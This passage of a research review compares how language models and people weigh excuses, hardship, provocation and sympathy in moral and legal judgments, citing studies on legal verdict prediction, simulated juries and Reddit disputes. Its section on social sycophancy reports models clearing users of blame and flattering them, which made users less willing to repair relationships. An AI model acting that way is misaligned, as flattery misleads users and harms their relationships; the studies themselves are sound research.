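| | Poor parent | Well-paid parent |
|---|---|---|
| Child is starving, with no other way to get food | Necessity and hardship | Necessity alone (a flood has cut off the town and its banks) |
| Child has eaten | Hardship alone | Neither |

A judge who considers only necessity will base the verdict on whether the child is hungry and treat both parents the same. A judge who also considers hardship will blame the poor parent less than the well-paid one when the child has eaten. The question would need a scale of blame, because a partial excuse can lower a rating without changing the answer from "not permissible" to "permissible".

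Vignettes that vary only hardship and have ratings from both people and models are hard to find and may not exist. Madur's story has no human ratings, and it has no version with a poor parent whose child has eaten or a well-paid parent whose child is starving. A model that excuses every poor thief and condemns every rich one would therefore give the same three answers as a model that considers only whether the children are hungry.

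## Criminal defences, provocation and sympathetic defendants

A criminal court considers need when it decides guilt, but considers poverty only at sentencing. If Daniel stole bread because his daughter was starving and he had no other way to feed her, he may have a defence that leads to an acquittal. If he was only behind on the rent, the court will convict him, though his poverty may shorten his sentence.

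### The order of a court's questions

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, describe three questions that courts in civil law countries such as Germany and South Korea ask in order. The table adds the question of what sentence to impose after a conviction.

| Stage | Question | Examples | If the defendant succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
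| Offence | Do his conduct and state of mind fit the definition of the crime? | He took the wrong van by mistake | Acquittal |
| Justification | Was the act permissible in the circumstances? | Self-defence, necessity | Acquittal |
| Excuse | Can the court hold this person responsible? | Insanity, childhood, duress | Acquittal |
| Sentence | How much punishment should he get? | Hardship, provocation | A lighter sentence |

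A court would deal with Daniel's mistake about the white van at the first stage. Theft requires an intention to take someone else's property, and he has none, so he doesn't need a defence. Incapacity comes later because a person with a severe mental illness can take a van on purpose and without justification, yet be unable to understand that it is wrong. Common law countries such as England and the United States divide the questions less formally, but they also distinguish the definition of a crime from the defences to it.

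Provocation is normally only a partial excuse, so it seldom leads to an acquittal. In many common law countries, provocation or a newer defence based on loss of control can reduce murder to manslaughter. For most other crimes, provocation can affect only the sentence.

Each of the first three stages has a yes-or-no answer, and a court that acquits at any of them goes no further. A study of verdicts can therefore show whether a model accepts a complete defence, but not how much weight it gives a partial excuse.

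### Convicting people whom the court acquitted

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's verdict from a description of the facts. Jeong and Lee argue that models have a guilty bias in this task, meaning they convict too readily. They attribute the bias to the available texts. Written judgments usually describe the facts as the prosecution presented them, and most cases in the standard datasets end in a conviction.

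To measure the bias, Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts. The courts convicted 1,291 of the defendants. They acquitted 1,464 because the prosecution hadn't established the offence, 431 because of a justification, and 226 because they couldn't hold the defendant responsible. The models answered the three legal questions first on their own and then with a simulated defence lawyer. The false-guilty rate is the share of acquitted defendants whom a model convicts, and the false-not-guilty rate is the share of convicted defendants whom it acquits. Jeong and Lee report the false-not-guilty rate only for the three small open models.

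| Model | False guilty, alone | False guilty, with lawyer | False not guilty, alone | False not guilty, with lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.5% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 46.4% | 45.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.2% | 29.9% | 1.2% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.7% | 58.5% | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.8% | 62.0% | – | – |

On its own, Qwen-2.5-7B convicted 90% of the people the courts convicted and 84% of those they acquitted, so its verdict hardly depended on the case. Gemma's results were similar, while Llama wrongly convicted and wrongly acquitted many people.

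These errors don't come from any special difficulty with excuses. Qwen wrongly convicted 86% of the defendants against whom the prosecution hadn't established an offence, 86% of those with a justification and 73% of those the court couldn't hold responsible. Its rate was lowest in the last group, where a model that mainly discounted excuses would have had its highest.

The bias also depends on how researchers ask for the verdict. On a set of Chinese cases with artificially written acquittals, Qwen was far too lenient when it gave a verdict directly, with a false-guilty rate of 30% and a false-not-guilty rate of 70%. It became harsh, with rates of 53% and 4%, when it first had to sort the facts under headings such as the act and the state of mind and then answer the three questions.

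Another reason real acquittals are a hard test is that the model reads the facts as the prosecution alleged them. If the court acquitted someone because a witness proved unreliable, the allegations may not show it, and a careful human reader might also convict. Some of the errors in the table therefore probably reflect missing information more than a tendency to convict.

### Two remedies

Jeong and Lee's remedy has one model play both judge and defence lawyer. At each stage, the model first rules as judge, then writes the strongest defence that the stated facts allow, and then rules again given that defence.

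In one of the Korean cases, a 76-year-old man lost money at cards, came back with a knife, threatened to kill the defendant and cut him on the abdomen and elbow. Someone took the knife away. The defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck and called the police twice, and the man died of the compression. The model first ruled that the danger had ended once the knife was gone, and that ten minutes of pressure was excessive. In the role of lawyer, it argued that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had held him down only until the police came. It then accepted self-defence. The facts were the same both times, so the ruling changed because the model gave more attention to those that favoured the defendant.

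The simulated lawyer made the small models more lenient, but it also made them better at telling guilty defendants from acquitted ones. Without it, Qwen convicted guilty defendants only 6 percentage points more often than acquitted ones, and with it the difference grew to 52 points. For Llama the difference rose from 18 to 35 points, and for Gemma from 9 to 34. But GPT-4.1-mini's false-guilty rate barely changed on the Korean cases, so a simulated lawyer may help larger models less.

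It also has a drawback, since Qwen with a lawyer acquitted nearly a third of the people whom the courts had convicted. About 92% of these false acquittals came at the offence stage. In roughly two thirds of those, the model's answer was "no" even though, according to its own reasoning, the facts fitted the definition of the crime. Jeong and Lee defend this trade-off by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible while a false acquittal can be corrected. This is doubtful as a general rule, because many legal systems forbid a second trial after a final acquittal.

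A model's false-guilty rate can fall simply because the model has become more willing to acquit everyone. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) designs its test around this problem, which is the legal version of the distinction between baseline severity and the mitigation effect. The test uses 11,478 matched pairs of case descriptions covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. In each pair, the first description supports the charge, and the second changes a single decisive condition so that the charge fails. That condition concerns excuse in 46.5% of the pairs. A model should convict on the first description and acquit on the second.

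To correct these errors, the researchers compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) for the two versions in pairs it already judged correctly. Adding the difference to the activations for a wrongly convicted case moved the verdict towards acquittal, but it also weakened correct convictions. They reduced the part of the adjustment that affected correct convictions, made it no larger than each case seemed to need, and built the result into the model's weights with a penalty for disturbing other correct answers.

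After this edit, Qwen3-8B had a false-guilty rate of 8.4% and a false-not-guilty rate of 8.6% on the test pairs. With Jeong and Lee's simulated lawyer, the same model's rates were 10.1% and 38.7%. Wang and colleagues also compared the edit with a uniform shift towards acquittal that corrected as many false convictions. The uniform shift overturned 17.5% of Qwen's correct convictions, compared with 8.5% for the edit.

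Ordinary further training on the pairs did even better, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers tried cases from other sources. Some of these cases had enough evidence for a conviction, while others lacked a decisive fact or contained only an accusation. The further-trained models convicted in 94% to 97% of the cases without enough evidence. They had probably learned to recognise how the pairs were written rather than the law.

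The edit had mixed results on these cases. Qwen convicted more often when the evidence was sufficient than when it was insufficient, and in one set the edit widened this gap from 11 to 41 percentage points. In the other set, the gap grew only from 34 to 37 points. The false-guilty rate in that set fell from 63% to about 50%, but mostly because the edited model acquitted more often regardless of the evidence.

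Both studies measure error against the law. Jeong and Lee use court verdicts. Wang and colleagues use labels based on legal rules, and annotators trained in criminal law checked a sample of them. Neither study collected ordinary people's judgments. Jurors or newspaper readers might well have sided with the model over the court in the case of the man with his knee on his attacker's neck, so nobody can calculate a mitigation gap from these error rates.

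### Provocation

Jeong and Lee don't list provocation among the courts' grounds for acquittal. Wang and colleagues ask only whether the facts establish a charge, and provocation usually doesn't change that. The comparisons of people and models on ignorance, orders and need don't vary provocation. None of this evidence shows whether models give provocation more or less weight than people do.

Self-defence is a poor substitute for provocation, though the same fight can involve both. In another of the Korean cases, a passenger kicked a car door as he got out, and when the driver asked why, the passenger punched him in the eye and chest. The driver grappled with him to hold him back, they fell, and the passenger hit his head and later died. The driver was trying to stop an attack. If he had waited until the passenger was walking away and then punched him, the attack would have been over and he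 could have pleaded only that he was angry.

Jeong and Lee's false acquittals are weak evidence that a model might treat provoked defendants too leniently. Qwen made 404 false acquittals with the simulated lawyer, and 171 were in cases of assault or injury, where it typically gave too much credit to a claim of self-defence when both sides had been fighting. A model that mistakes a mutual fight for self-defence could acquit a provoked man altogether. But the simulated lawyer had instructions to look for the victim's fault, so the errors may reflect those instructions more than the model.

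A direct test could ask people and models to rate blame or choose a sentence in three versions of Daniel's case: one in which the neighbour never attacks Daniel's father, one in which Daniel takes the van immediately after the attack, and one in which he takes it two days later. If provocation mitigates because rage interferes with self-control, the delay should remove most of its effect. If it mitigates because the neighbour deserved some retaliation, the delay should matter much less.

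### Sympathetic defendants on appeal

Judges sometimes treat two defendants differently when the law gives them no reason to. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested this with four versions of a real war crimes appeal from an international tribunal. Each version paired one of two fictitious defendants with one of two precedents (earlier decisions on the same legal question). Only one precedent supported the trial court's decision. The defendants differed in nationality, biography and attitude (MindBlog, *Decision-making*, 2017).

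Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide whether to uphold a conviction, and varied the defendant and the precedent between judges. The rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and didn't mention those characteristics.

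The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of precedent, because with about 16 judges reading each precedent, chance alone could produce a difference of around 35 percentage points. The researchers also deliberately chose a weak precedent, which a judge can give little weight without defying the law.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools in the same experiment. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy and not on the law, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern.

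Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and the sympathetic portrayal didn't. They call GPT-4o a formalist, a judge who applies legal rules and leaves out other considerations, and they could not change this by prompting. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post that the model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic details and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

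Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared the newer GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a civil case about a passenger injured in a friend's car. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the study also varied sympathy for the parties, along with the place of the accident and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule ties the answer to a specific fact, and a standard leaves the judge to weigh several. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, so sympathy can't have changed any of its decisions.

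The follow-up is weaker evidence that models and judges differ, though. The human results come from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which found no evidence that sympathy affected the 61 judges and at best weak evidence that the law did. GPT-5 therefore differed from these judges in how closely it followed the law, not in how it treated a sympathetic party.

### Liking a defendant and excusing him

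If a sympathetic portrayal counts as a mitigating detail, the war crimes appeal shows a positive gap, because the portrayal affected the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's. But a defendant's nationality, biography and attitude don't show whether anyone threatened him or whether he misunderstood what he was doing. The appeal therefore doesn't show how GPT-4o would treat a defendant, sympathetic or not, who had acted under threat.

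Some details make a person more likeable and also strengthen their excuse. In one experiment from *Heart Versus Head* (2015), judges were more willing to discharge a credit card debt that had paid for a sick relative's care than one that had paid for a spring break trip. Caring for a relative makes the borrower more likeable and gives him a pressing reason to borrow. In cases involving threats, a researcher could separate the two effects by describing a pleasant defendant and an unpleasant one, each with and without coercion. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses simulated jurors to examine a further complication, the defendant's own plea.

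The stage of the case matters too. The judges and GPT-4o were deciding an appeal on one question of law, where a defendant's life story has no official role, though it often has one at sentencing. *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney, 2024) cites Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), in which the US Supreme Court required sentencers to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. A model that ignores biography on appeal could still consider it at sentencing, in line with the law.

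Research on sentencing hasn't settled how much weight models give to mitigating circumstances. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. Judges' sentences vary around that average, so a model that reliably chose a middling sentence would do well by this measure, even if it gave little weight to the mitigating details on which judges disagree.

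### Whether a judge should ignore sympathy

Posner and Saran regard GPT-4o's formalism as a defect. They argue, in a passage quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), that human judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength" because judges can depart from rules that would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT decided almost as students do, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must also think professionals judge better than GPT. Posner repeated the point in a 2026 lecture, asking "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

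The comparison with students is weaker evidence than it seems. Experienced judges are probably better than students at many things, such as running a trial or assessing a witness, but some differences between the two groups may not be improvements. Long service could also make a judge more confident in his first impression of a defendant. Spamann and Klöhn, who ran the experiment with students, call the same sensitivity to sympathy "bias".

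It is also not clear that the judges in the war crimes case departed from a rule to avoid a bad outcome. The defendant's nationality and attitude don't make a conviction more or less just. If the judges had thought his life story was a good reason to reverse the conviction, they could have written that down, but they didn't. They may not have noticed its influence, or they may have known it wouldn't look like a proper reason.

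Posner's lecture suggests why a model would behave differently from judges. He argues that AI learns the "official story" of law from formal opinions, which don't reveal what actually moved the judge. The written reasons in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment fit this argument. Thousands of such opinions would contain many discussions of precedent and hardly any admissions that a judge liked the defendant, and training on them would explain why GPT-4o decides cases the way judges say they do.

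Many judges would call that a merit. *Heart Versus Head* notes that judicial oaths require them to set aside their feelings towards the parties. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge and co-author of *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, explains that when the law compels a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it". She may object to the rule in public, where others can answer, by adding a footnote or urging a higher court to reconsider. By contrast, The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Justice William Brennan, who thought that a judge's sensitivity to his passionate responses was both inevitable and desirable.

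Kidder and colleagues offer a better reason to worry about machine judges, one that concerns excuses more than charm. They defend a right to be an exception, which means that a person who says "my case is different" is entitled to have someone consider whether it is. Even a correct decision can violate this right. A lender that decided at random might approve a loan to someone whose circumstances excused a bad credit record, but it would not have considered those circumstances.

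They think empathy is especially suited to finding such circumstances. By empathy they mean sharing some of a person's feelings and imagining his situation as he experiences it, while keeping one's own point of view. They say a language model can only compare a case with patterns in past data, so it may miss what makes that case different.

Kidder and colleagues' own example doesn't quite support such a firm limit. They told GPT-4 about a job candidate whose gap in employment came from caring for a dying parent, and it leaned towards reconsidering him. The kidney stories are stronger evidence against the limit, since the models' ratings changed sharply when the patient had no easy way to learn the risk. In that sense his ignorance played a part in the judgment, as Kidder and colleagues require. They could fairly reply that the models were applying a general rule about ignorance, and that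 a truly unusual excuse would fit no rule. Researchers could test this with excuses that are unusual but good.

But their argument gives little support to Posner and Saran's judges. A right to be an exception entitles a defendant to have a court consider his circumstances and state of mind, but not to a lighter judgment because the judge likes him. Kidder and colleagues themselves warn that empathy can excuse too much and that it favours people who resemble the one judging. A judge will find it easier to imagine himself in the place of a fellow countryman, and the two defendants in the war crimes appeal differed in nationality, among other things.

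## Excuses offered by the person being judged

The judges and GPT-4o learned about the war crimes defendant from a neutral case file. In an ordinary dispute, an excuse usually comes from the person who would benefit if it were accepted.

A reader has no reason to doubt a narrator who writes that a man with a knife forced Daniel to take the van, but the plumber can disbelieve Daniel when he says so himself. By saying "He would have stabbed me," Daniel also admits that he took the van on purpose, which the plumber may not have known. If Daniel types his account into a chatbot and asks whether he did wrong, he is also the user, whom the developer has trained the model to help.

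Suppose Daniel admits taking a van but says he did it because he was threatened. If the threat would lower blame by two points when accepted as fact, and a listener thinks there is an even chance that Daniel is telling the truth about it, his plea should lower blame by about one point. If the listener had also been unsure whether Daniel took the van, his admission could cancel that reduction or even increase the blame. A small or negative mitigation effect for a pleaded excuse therefore doesn't show that a judge gives the excuse itself little weight.

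### Pleading before a simulated jury

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Cho-Ying Wu tested how defendants' statements affect models that play jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 contested criminal cases in which defendants could claim self-defence, duress, necessity, mistake or another defence. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fit a common stereotype and one who contradicted it, while the facts and evidence stayed the same. Each defendant gave a statement of about 15 sentences that might justify the conduct, appeal to emotion, express remorse or combine these. A practising lawyer checked the cases and statements.

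Each of 20 models played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The jurors chose a charge or "not guilty", with and without the statement. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the numbers of cases, defendants, jurors and models imply 480,000. A legal expert scored the severity of every charge from 0 (not guilty) to 15. The statement effect is the severity without the statement minus the severity with it. Like the mitigation effect, it is positive when the statement helps the defendant.

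Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. On average, the statements made verdicts more severe in 15 of the 20 models. The effect ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts became less severe after 8% of the statements and more severe after 14%.

The statement effect mainly measures what pleading adds to facts already on record, so these results don't show that the models gave excuses little weight. The lawyer's instructions ruled out decisive new facts, so the jurors could already find much of the basis for an excuse in the case file. In one case, the file mentions threatening messages that the victim may have sent to the defendant. Wu also didn't test a neutral statement of the same length, so chance or the extra text may explain some of the changed verdicts.

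### Emotion and remorse

The lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional power and for remorse. Wu then used a regression to estimate how each rating, and the match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics, affected the verdicts.

More emotional statements lowered severity in a modest majority of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it in others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. In a bribery case, one Haiku juror acquitted the defendant without his statement but convicted him when it was included, citing "his own admission". Remorse lowered severity in the DeepSeek V4 and Gemini models and some GPT models, but raised it in Grok-4.3 and a few other GPT models. It made no clear difference in about half of the 20 models. A matching background helped more consistently than emotion or remorse.

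A second regression let the effect of each factor depend on the others. The table gives some of its coefficients. A positive coefficient means less severe verdicts.

| Model | Emotion | Remorse | Emotion and remorse combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −2.79 | −2.97 | 4.69 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −2.63 | −3.29 | 4.54 |
| Grok-4.3 | −1.17 | −2.24 | 3.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.50 | −0.68 |

Wu concludes that emotion and remorse help when expressed together, but that either can backfire without the other. The first three models fit this pattern, but only eight of the 20 combined coefficients were statistically significant, and none of those eight were for Claude Opus 4.6. The coefficients also look larger than the effects they describe, because a more emotional statement scores higher on both the emotion term and the combined term, whose negative and positive coefficients partly cancel.

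### Twelve human jurors

Wu also asked 12 American lay participants to judge 25 of the more common and easily understood cases. They chose a verdict, read the defendant's statement, and chose again. Their second verdicts were 0.29 points more severe on average. The second verdict was less serious than the first 13% of the time and more serious 17%.

Among the participants, emotional statements helped defendants, while remorseful ones hurt them. In a regression with only these two variables, the coefficients were 0.173 for emotion and −0.168 for remorse, both significant at the 5% level. When participants chose a harsher verdict, their most common reason was that they took remorse as a sign of guilt, though some also found the statements performative.

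On the same 25 cases, the models' median statement effect was −0.36, close to the participants' −0.29, but individual models differed from people in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 reacted worse to statements than people did, with a gap of 0.57 (the participants' effect minus the model's), and Gemini 3 Flash reacted better, with a gap of −0.80.

Twelve people are too few to establish how jurors in general respond. They also judged the two versions of each case one after the other, which may have encouraged them to keep their first verdict, while the models judged the versions separately. Their hundreds of answers aren't independent, so the significance tests may overstate the certainty of the coefficients. Nearly all the participants described themselves as politically moderate, and Wu left the match between juror and defendant out of the regression on their answers. Wu offers the check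 as support for a similarity between models and people, not as a representative benchmark.

### Disputes from Am I the Asshole

On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The comment with the most net votes decides the forum's verdict. The poster is both the narrator and the person being judged, so any excuse in the post is part of their own defense.

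In one post, a woman's socially anxious sister asked her to buy emergency contraception, which the shop kept locked up. The woman refused, arguing that her sister needed to stop being afraid of talking to people. The top commenter blamed the woman, saying that the need for contraception was urgent and this was the wrong time to teach a lesson. Of seven models, two accepted the woman's defence and blamed only the sister, two blamed only the woman, two blamed nobody, and one blamed both.

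Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, chose this post partly because the models disagreed so much about it. They compared the verdicts of the same seven models, all now old, with the forum's verdicts on 10,826 posts. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

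| Judge | Only the poster at fault | Only the other party at fault | Agreement with the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 17.0% | 76.4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | 75.0% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7.3% | 88.1% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 8.3% | 86.9% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 55.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 14.7% | 60.8% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.2% | 1.0% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.52 |

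Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison were more lenient towards posters than the forum was, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were harsher. Mistral mostly blamed both parties or neither. These are differences in baseline severity. The researchers didn't remove the posters' excuses and ask the models again, so the figures don't show how much any excuse counted.

### Changing the narrator or adding a defence

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts from early 2025 in 11 ways that kept the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged the originals and the rewrites.

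Retelling a post in the third person, with the poster as "the main person", changed 27.3% of the models' verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's language changed 21.3%. Adding a sentence of self-justification, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", changed 11.0%. The models gave inconsistent answers to 8.3% of the unaltered posts when the researchers asked three times, so the 11.0% is not far above chance variation.

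Many of these changes didn't alter whether the poster was blamed. For example, a model might first blame only the poster and then blame both parties. The two changes of narration switched the verdict between blaming and clearing the poster in about 13% of judgments. The researchers don't give this figure for self-justification alone, but it was about 7% for the three edits meant to favour the poster (self-justification, a claim that friends agreed, and a claim that the other party often behaved badly). Of those reversals, 1,404 went against the poster and 938 went in the poster's favour.

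Self-justification raised the share of verdicts blaming only the poster by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine had questioned her decision to drink Earl Grey. He ended by asking whether he was wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When a rewritten version replaced his question with a claim that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him.

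Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. But the self-justifying edit often removed text as well as adding it. It cut the man's doubt about his conduct from the tea story and "I felt bad for blowing up" from another post, so the models may have reacted to the missing regret. The added sentence also contains no excuse. In it, the person claims to have done nothing wrong but doesn't mention a threat or a misunderstanding, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to either plea.

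When the researchers sent only the post, without asking for a verdict, the share of answers blaming only the poster also fell, from 38.2% to 9.2% on a sample balanced across verdicts. About a fifth of the free-form replies gave advice without blaming or clearing anyone. Another model sorted all the free-form replies into five verdict categories. It matched human raters only about half the time, though it did much better at telling whether a reply blamed the poster at all. An ordinary user who describes a quarrel is therefore less likely to be told he was wrong than the structured tests suggest.

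### When the accused is the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to undue protection of a person's self-image, which includes approving of their conduct. In one of its examples, a forum user had left rubbish hanging from a branch in a park and gave the excuse that there were no bins. GPT-4o cleared the user of blame and praised their intention to clean up. The forum's verdict was that the user should have taken the rubbish home.

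In one study, eight models cleared the poster in 42% of cases, on average, where the forum had blamed him, with a range of 18% to 65%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found an average of 51%.

That leniency can affect what users do next. In the second study's live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally reward excessive forgiveness.

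The rates of 42% and 51% probably overstate favouritism. Both studies calculated them from posts where the forum had blamed the poster, so even random errors about the poster's guilt counted as leniency. A test of favouritism needs to check whether the verdict changes when the other party tells the story.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave models two versions of 1,000 disputes. One was the original forum post, whose writer the forum had cleared of blame, and the other was a rewrite that told the same conflict from the other party's side. They used both the consumer app and the programming interface, through which developers send requests directly. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

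| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models found neither side at fault more often in the app than through the programming interface, while DeepSeek did this much less often in the app. Apps often add their own instructions about tone and behaviour, but the study can't show whether these caused the differences. Most research uses the programming interface, so it may underestimate how often ordinary users of some chatbots hear that they did nothing wrong.

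A model can clear both sides without favouring the narrator. The models could only answer that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, so a model that blamed nobody would have cleared both. The two accounts can also contain different excuses. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, it was a "much-needed night" with coworkers. People who heard only one side might also side with the narrator, and the study has no human ratings of the rewritten versions.

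These counts at least depend on the verdict rather than the tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that scores on several common measures of social sycophancy, such as whether a reply validates the user or softens its criticism, rise when researchers make a reply more receptive without changing its conclusion. A measure based on tone may therefore count a kind reply as sycophantic even when it tells the user he was wrong.

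### The same excuse for a stranger and a user

The same model could be strict towards third parties and lenient towards its user. The paired disputes suggest this, because a model that sides with the teenager against the mother may clear the mother when she is the one asking. The third-person retellings offer weaker support. Across the two changes of narration, 1,852 reversals went against the poster and 1,254 went in the poster's favour. But these counts include the first-person rewrites, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the wording of the possible verdicts to suit each kind of narration.

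None of these studies tests the same excuse from both a third party and the user, comparing each story with a version that omits the excuse. Such a comparison would have to separate two kinds of leniency, as in these invented ratings of Daniel's blame.

| Who tells the story | Without the threat | With the threat | Mitigation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrator, to either model | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
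| Daniel, as the user of model C | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Daniel, as the user of model D | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Model C assigns less blame to its user than to someone else, whether or not the user has an excuse, but the threat reduces blame by the same amount for both. With Model D, the threat reduces blame more when the user offers it as an excuse than when someone else does.

Model D's result would be especially suspicious because Daniel, unlike the narrator of a vignette, could be lying. That doubt should make the mitigation effect smaller for a user's plea, so a larger effect would suggest favouritism. Researchers could check by making the plumber the user and having him report what Daniel told him about the knife. If the threat then counted for less than in the narrator's version, the model might be favouring the plumber or discounting the excuse because it is second-hand. Adding a message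 from a witness whom both men trust, confirming the threat, would help to distinguish these explanations.

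## Whether reasoning, instructions or changes to internal states alter the weight

Suppose Daniel takes a van after a man threatens him with a knife. A trusted witness confirms the threat, but a model still reduces its blame of Daniel by less than people do. The model may have missed the threat, which is easy if the story mentions it in half a sentence. It may have registered the threat but given it little weight. Or it may have identified the threat as an excuse but based its rating on another principle, such as giving everyone who takes a van the same rating. All three could produce identical ratings. To find the cause, a researcher has to alter the prompt or the model and check whether the ratings change.

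| Cause of the gap | Asked to retell the story | Reasoning mode on | Told to consider the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model missed the threat | Often leaves out the knife | Gap shrinks if the reasoning picks up the threat | Gap shrinks |
| It gave the threat little weight | Mentions the knife | Gap stays about the same | Blame falls if the model takes the prompt as a hint |
| It applied another principle | Mentions the knife, and may add that it excuses Daniel | Gap stays or grows, and the reasoning states the principle | Gap stays unless the prompt also rules out the principle |

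These predictions are rough because longer reasoning might also change a model's judgment of how much a threat should count. They also cover only a positive gap. In the kidney stories, the models gave ignorance more weight than people did, so the question there is whether reasoning reduces that weight.

### Reasoning mode in the kidney stories

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, tested seven models with reasoning mode on and off. It compared the two modes most closely in the stories where Patient B either gave up his habit after the diagnosis or carried on. Reasoning mode raised responsibility ratings in five of the seven models. On the five-point scale, the average increase across all seven was 0.11 for the habit, 0.36 for the kidney disease and 0.56 for missing the transplant, and only the last two increases were statistically significant. Averaged over the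 three questions, ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose by more than 0.7 points, while those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite barely changed or fell slightly.

Configurations with reasoning mode on gave higher ratings, which were closer to people's. On responsibility for missing the transplant, they averaged 3.55, compared with 3.23 with reasoning mode off and 3.56 for people. But these averages combine patients who stopped with patients who didn't, so they measure only overall severity. A model could match the human average and still give B's change of habit twice as much weight as people do, or none.

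Hosseini and colleagues don't report how much reasoning mode changed the effect of B's ignorance. Eight of the 19 configurations used reasoning mode, and on every question, what B knew affected the ratings of nearly all 19 more than it affected people's ratings. Reasoning mode therefore didn't reduce the effect of ignorance to the human level. It may have made the effect somewhat weaker or stronger, or left it unchanged if it raised the fault ratings of informed and uninformed patients by the same amount.

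Reasoning mode also moved the models' choice of who gets the kidney further from people's. The seven models chose the random draw 88.0% of the time with reasoning mode on and 81.5% with it off, while people gave the kidney to Patient A in 67.6% of cases. Most of the change came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which chose A 32.8% of the time without reasoning mode and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4-mini, which went from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A at most 5% of the time in either mode. With reasoning mode on, the models thus tended to rate B as more responsible but were less likely to deny B the kidney because of it, as one would expect if they apply a separate principle of equal treatment.

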